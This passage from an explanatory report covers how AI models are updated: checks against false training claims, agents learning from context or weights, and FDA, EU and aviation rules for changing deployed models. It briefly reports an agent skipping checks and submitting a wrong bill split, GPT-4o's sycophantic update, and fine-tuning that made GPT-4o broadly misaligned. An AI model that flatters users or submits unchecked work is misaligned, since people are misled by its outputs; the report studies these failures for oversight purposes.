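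Another check held a claim back if the original model gave it less than about 1/400 of the probability of the model's own answer, averaged over tokens. Suppose the names are single tokens and the model gives Tan a probability of 0.9 and Osei 0.001. Osei is 900 times less likely, so the check holds back the true news. It would also hold back a false report naming anyone equally unlikely. In the experiments, it held back 77 percent of the false claims about known facts and 75 percent of the legitimate updates. Metales and Grabenheinrich also give a new office-holder as an example of this difficulty.

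They then added a route for evidence, which let a claim through if a trusted source stated the same thing. The table shows results for the smallest model, with a simulated judge that was right 90 percent of the time and sources for half the claims.

| Checks | Updates learned (%) | New facts learned (%) | False claims about known facts learned (%) | Old facts kept (%) | False claims per 1,000 trained on |
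|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90 | 81 | 18 | 93 | 44 |
| Judge and comparison with old answer | 24 | 60 | 7 | 97 | 32 |
| Both, plus evidence route | 62 | 72 | 9 | 94 | 24 |

When every claim had sources, the system learned 98 percent of the updates. With phi4 or Llama 3.2 in place of the simulated judge, the model learned about a fifth of the updates through the judge alone and almost half with the evidence route added. The evidence route helps because it can accept a well-sourced claim that the judge has rejected.

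How well retrieval works depends on the sources. When false sources supported 30 percent of the false claims about known facts, there were 65 false claims per 1,000, compared with 41 for the judge alone. Copied sources add no independent evidence, so checking the town's official record is more useful than counting documents that name Osei.

The models were small and the claims were single sentences, so the percentages may not apply to a large commercial system. Unrelated regression tests would probably miss a false claim in other systems too, because the claim can be very narrow. To catch it, the developer needs to test that particular fact against a source other than the one that supplied the training claim.

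### Experience in context or in the weights

Some knowledge consists of procedures rather than single facts, such as how a database is organised or which program sends a payment request. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares keeping this kind of knowledge in an agent's context with training it into the weights.

The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks involved repairing a code library, managing files, making measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. The agent received the tasks in five different orders and made 16 attempts at each before it could learn from that task. Only these attempts counted toward the score, so a higher score meant that earlier tasks had helped with later ones.

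In the context methods, the agent kept records of earlier attempts and read them before the next task. To update the weights instead, the researchers trained an adapter that persisted from task to task, using either GRPO or SDPO as the learning rule. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the better attempts. SDPO trains the model to match a copy of itself that has also seen a successful attempt or feedback on the result. The table shows average success rates (%), using the context method with the best overall average.

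| Method | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context gave a much larger gain than either learning rule alone. Adding GRPO raised the average by another 2.2 points, but the standard errors of the two averages are 1.0 and 1.3, so this difference could be due to chance. However, GRPO raised the average under all four ways of managing the context, which is stronger evidence for combining them than that one comparison.

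In the file tasks, the agent did 11 to 16 points better when it stored only successful attempts in memory than when it also stored failed ones. In the code tasks, storing failures too gave slightly better results. A rule for cleaning up the memory therefore needs testing in each environment where the agent will work.

With experience in context, the agent no longer had to look up the same instructions repeatedly, but this also led it to skip checks. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query. In one file task, it had to split a $119 bill equally among four people, at $29.75 each. In one attempt with its records in context, it requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted the work without checking. Ten of the 16 attempts at this task succeeded. With GRPO added, all 16 succeeded, and the agent more often inspected the result before submitting.

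GRPO probably helped because its reward depended on the current task, so an outdated shortcut could lose reward. But an agent that uses both methods has two changing parts, so the developer would have to save both the adapter and the records that were in context to reproduce its behaviour. The main experiment measured success within each environment, not whether the agent kept its general abilities, so those need separate tests.

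### Is retrieval the safer default?

Metales and Grabenheinrich call retrieval the "safer default" for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed, but their experiments don't establish this because they didn't test a retrieval system. Thede and colleagues did compare the methods, using real changes from Wikidata, and found that retrieval, or continual fine-tuning combined with model merging, could outperform the specialised editing methods. The results from Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest a similar advantage for context in general, although their agent reused past attempts rather than looking up facts.

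For Port Ellery's mayor, retrieval seems the best choice. The developer can find the notice, replace it after the next election and identify which old tests it affects. None of this is as easy with a trained adapter or a long series of edits. The advantage would shrink quickly if strangers could edit the document store or if nobody checked that the model followed what it retrieved.

Retrieval also adds a search and a longer input to every request, and Thede and colleagues note that it struggles with questions that combine several facts. Updating the weights makes more sense for a stable fact that people ask about constantly, or for a device that has no access to a document store.

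A system can use both. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest holding new claims in an erasable memory, with a record of their sources, until enough independent evidence supports writing them into the weights. They have not tested this. It might work well for the date of Port Ellery's founding, but less well for its mayor, because the next election might be close by the time there was enough evidence.

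## Approving changes in advance: the FDA's change control plans

OpenAI, Cursor and xAI decided for themselves when a changed model was ready for use, but a company that sells a medical device in the United States often can't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a particular version, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls this the update problem. Regulators built the system for products such as drugs, which stay the same, and now have to decide whether to authorise only the version they examined or also a device that keeps learning.

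A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified changes to a device without applying to the FDA again. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The FDA treats the plan as a technical characteristic of the device, so the authorisation covers both the starting version and the procedure for replacing it.

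### The law and the guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The provision, section 360e-4 in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, applies to all medical devices, with or without AI. It requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak device authorised by promising to improve it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device does not work as intended.

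Another rule limits gradual drift between products. Many devices reach the market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the predicate that the FDA authorised, not one that was later changed under a plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The current edition (August 2025) recommends the same three parts. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes how to decide whether a change needs a new submission under the current edition, and the steps match those of 2024.

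The guidance is not binding, and using a plan is optional, as FDA officials stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). But if a manufacturer deviates from an authorised plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### What may change

The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from a new make of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The description also states how often updates will come and whether every device gets the same update.

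The table shows some of the FDA's hypothetical examples.

| Device | Change made under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with detection of emergencies within a set margin | A claim to predict emergencies before they start |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on more smartphones that meet a camera specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
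| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker | Better detection and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes a change that the plan lists but judges the results by a different standard. It therefore needs a new submission, because the plan authorises a change only together with its specified test. In the monitor example, the retrained network turns out to predict emergencies, but the manufacturer can't advertise this because nobody specified how to validate such predictions.

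Some changes outside the plan are too minor to need a submission, and the manufacturer only has to record them. Changing the plan itself usually requires a submission, because a manufacturer that could rewrite the tests without review could make almost any change pass.

### The protocol for making and testing changes

The protocol covers data, retraining, evaluation and release. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the data it uses to train the network and to choose between candidate versions. The test data should generally come from several other sites. The protocol also states what triggers retraining and which parts of the software may change. The manufacturer has to justify each change to the number of units or layers.

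The evaluation needs pass marks and statistical tests fixed in advance. Suppose the intensive-care monitor's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may fall by no more than 3 percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on the same 1,000 emergencies. The original detects 900 and the new version 895, because the new one misses 25 that the original caught and catches 20 that the original missed. The change is −0.5 points, with a standard error of about

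√(25 + 20)/1,000 = 0.67 points

The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is therefore −0.5 − 1.96 × 0.67 = −1.8 points. This is within the margin, so the update passes. With the same proportions but only 200 emergencies, the lower end would be −3.4 points and the update would fail, because the test would be too small to rule out an unacceptable loss.

The new version passes even though it misses 25 emergencies that the old one would have caught. The result supports a claim about average performance across patients, but a doctor who has learned which cases the monitor handles well may have to relearn this.

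The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version just before it, to catch a slow decline in performance that frequent updates can hide.

If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. It may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is reasonable when, for example, a file was corrupted, but it also gives a bad update more chances to pass by luck.

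The protocol describes how the manufacturer will inform users of a release and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA gives rollback little attention. Its list of questions to consider includes whether there will be a plan to return devices to an earlier version "if applicable". A tested rollback procedure should be standard for a network that may fail in ways its tests did not cover.

### The assessment of effects

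The impact assessment compares the original device with versions that each have only one of the changes, and sets out the benefits and risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect matters, since its changes looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately.

The manufacturer writes this assessment before the new weights exist, and so can only predict their effects. The number of possible combinations of changes grows as quickly as it did with FlexOlmo's optional modules. The FDA's preference for a short list limits that number, but evidence about any particular version still has to come from the protocol's tests.

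### Automatic and continuous updates

The guidance also covers updates that software makes without human review, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency will consider plans for these updates but notes that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update can do and discuss the plan with the agency before applying.

This scheme would suit a program that retrains a network every month, runs the agreed tests and releases the new version only if it passes. Updating the weights after every patient would leave no time for those tests, so the manufacturer of such a network would instead need a limit that holds for every set of weights the network could reach, such as a proven region. The FDA does not ask for such a proof, which would be hard to supply for large networks.

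Plans may also let devices at different hospitals learn separately. The manufacturer then has to test each hospital's version, often with few local cases. If a hospital records 200 emergencies a year, a year of data would be too little for its version to pass the test in the monitor example.

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another, which raises a further difficulty. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for these automated judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each change a judge selects. This would slow updates, but without it the judge's errors could carry over into the device. An FDA discussion paper from 2026 on generative AI devices asks how to evaluate a supervising AI agent, but doesn't specify the evidence needed for a change that an automated judge has selected.

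### Fibresolve, an authorised device

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the software and its change control plan through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan.

The plan uses older names for its parts. "Pre-specifications" define which types of change are allowed, and an "algorithm change protocol" defines how to develop, test and control them. The device itself is locked, so its weights stay fixed between releases. To release the update, the manufacturer had to

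1. keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets;
2. evaluate the new version on a locked test set;
3. meet the statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity set for the original device (specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears);
4. show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

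The subgroup comparison is important because the targets alone would allow performance to decline. In a hypothetical case where the target for sensitivity is 80 percent and the original version reached 90, a new version at 82 would meet the target but miss almost twice as many cases. The comparison can also reveal an update that helps most patients but harms a smaller group, if the test set includes enough patients from that group.

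The FDA recommends that the labelling of a device like this tell users that it uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should summarise current performance, describe the data behind the change and explain how users will hear about new versions. It should not mention changes the user's version doesn't yet have. A doctor can then tell which version the published results describe, which GPT-4o's users could not easily do after its rollback.

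### How common the plans are, and how well they work

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Few have change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7 percent) had a plan, 15 of them in radiology. The FDA did not finalise its guidance on these plans until December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

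These figures count only plans, and little public evidence shows how many manufacturers have used theirs or whether the updated devices work better for patients. Outsiders would also struggle to check results for different groups, because only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity.

Measuring improvement is difficult when the test data change along with the device. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) propose separate measures for how much an update improves performance, how a change in the data affects it, and how much earlier knowledge the model retains. Suppose a model scores 90 on last year's patients but only 80 on this year's, who are harder to diagnose. After an update, it scores 86 on this year's patients and 87 on last year's. The update has added 6 points on current patients and lost 3 on earlier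 ones, while the change in patients lowered the old model's score by 10. Someone who saw only the yearly scores, 90 and then 86, would conclude that the update had made the model worse.

*Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises regulators for not specifying how to quantify safety over time. It suggests continuous limits on several measures, including cumulative regret, which adds up how much worse a system's decisions were than the best available alternative. Devices that stayed well within their limits could have fewer reviews. This seems sensible where the right diagnosis soon becomes known, but for a slow-developing disease the measurements could arrive years after the update.

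### The European Union

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the United States leaves rules on continual learning to agencies like the FDA, while the EU covers it in its general AI Act. The Act treats most medical AI as high-risk, and its requirements add to the EU's existing rules for medical devices.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

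The principle is close to the FDA's, but the Act is much less detailed about what a plan must include. A provider could describe a future change as "retraining on new hospital data", which would be almost useless for verification. Adding a test set, a margin and a rule for rejecting failures would make that description a real constraint.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Suppose a device misreads 10 percent of scans, and doctors who see its output fix half of the errors. If the manufacturer trains the device on the doctors' final diagnoses, 5 percent of the training labels repeat the device's mistakes. A test scored against the same diagnoses would count those mistakes as correct. The manufacturer needs some labels from doctors who have not seen the device's output.

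The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

### People who modify general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the legal provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company's duties as provider then cover only the modification, for example documenting the new training data.

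Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. The datasets that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned had 6,000 examples each, or a few million tokens at a few hundred tokens per example. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so such fine-tuning needs roughly a millionth of the original computation, far below the threshold. The threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, and anyone who builds a high-risk system on the modified model will still have to meet the high-risk duties. But a chatbot outside the high-risk categories could change substantially without anyone becoming its new provider.

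The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, has a better trigger for updating a safety report. Developers of the most powerful models submit the report to the EU's AI Office and agree to update it when they have reason to believe their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or a serious incident could each be such a reason. If the developer makes the change itself, it should finish the updated report before releasing the changed model.

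This rule covers changes that leave the weights unchanged, such as giving a model access to a command line. However, it relies on the developer to recognise that a change matters. OpenAI believed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was an improvement, so such a rule might not have prompted a new report.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that finish learning before they enter service and excludes online learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and treats assuring each as a separate problem.

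An airline could therefore receive a retrained network as a new, tested version, but neither document provides a way to approve weights that change in flight. The 2016 FAA-sponsored study had already found such weights hard to verify.

This caution makes sense because a hospital can keep using the old version while the manufacturer tests a new one. But a controller for a damaged aircraft has to learn within seconds, so requiring a test before each release would remove the main benefit of learning in flight. The closest equivalent would be advance approval of fixed limits around the network, like those on NASA's F-15.

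### Should regulators freeze each version?

The case for freezing a device starts with the fact that a test result applies only to the version tested. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that a learning device may diverge from the one the FDA reviewed, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) adds that patients may then face risks that did not exist at approval. Under a change control plan, the manufacturer also trains the new version, tests it and decides whether it has passed. The manufacturer keeps the evidence in its own records, and the FDA does not intend to re-examine these changes when it reviews a later application. Patients may therefore depend on an update that nobody outside the company has checked.

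Supporters of plans can reply that a frozen device does not stay equally safe. Hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients, so the conditions in the original tests gradually stop matching those in which the device is used. The surgeons' society SAGES, in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated applications could delay beneficial improvements. A plan also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so the manufacturer can't choose whichever test makes the new version look best. A review conducted after the results are known needs other safeguards against this.

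Whether advance approval does less harm than reviewing each update depends largely on how often a bad update would pass the plan's tests. Suppose a device reads scans from 2,000 people with a disease each year. A good update detects the disease in another 3 percent of them, or 60 a year, so delaying it six months for review leads to 30 missed diagnoses. A bad update misses 60 more a year and stays in use for two years before anyone notices, which leads to 120. If the review would catch every bad update, skipping it does less harm as long as fewer than one in five updates are bad. If the manufacturer could detect a bad update within six months, that limit would rise to one in two. Good monitoring therefore strengthens the case for advance approval as much as good tests do.

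Advance approval seems better for a device with a narrow task, a reliable reference standard and occasional retraining, which broadly describes Fibresolve. The manufacturer should still send the FDA each update's test results, which would allow outside checks without making patients wait for them.

The case for approving changes in advance is weaker for a medical chatbot or an agent that learns as it works. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes change control plans as the main regulatory route for such systems, including ones that train themselves. But a plan can set pass marks only for failures that someone has thought of. OpenAI's release checks, for example, had no test for sycophancy. Until developers can say in advance what a safe update to such a system looks like, regulators have good reason to examine each major version themselves.
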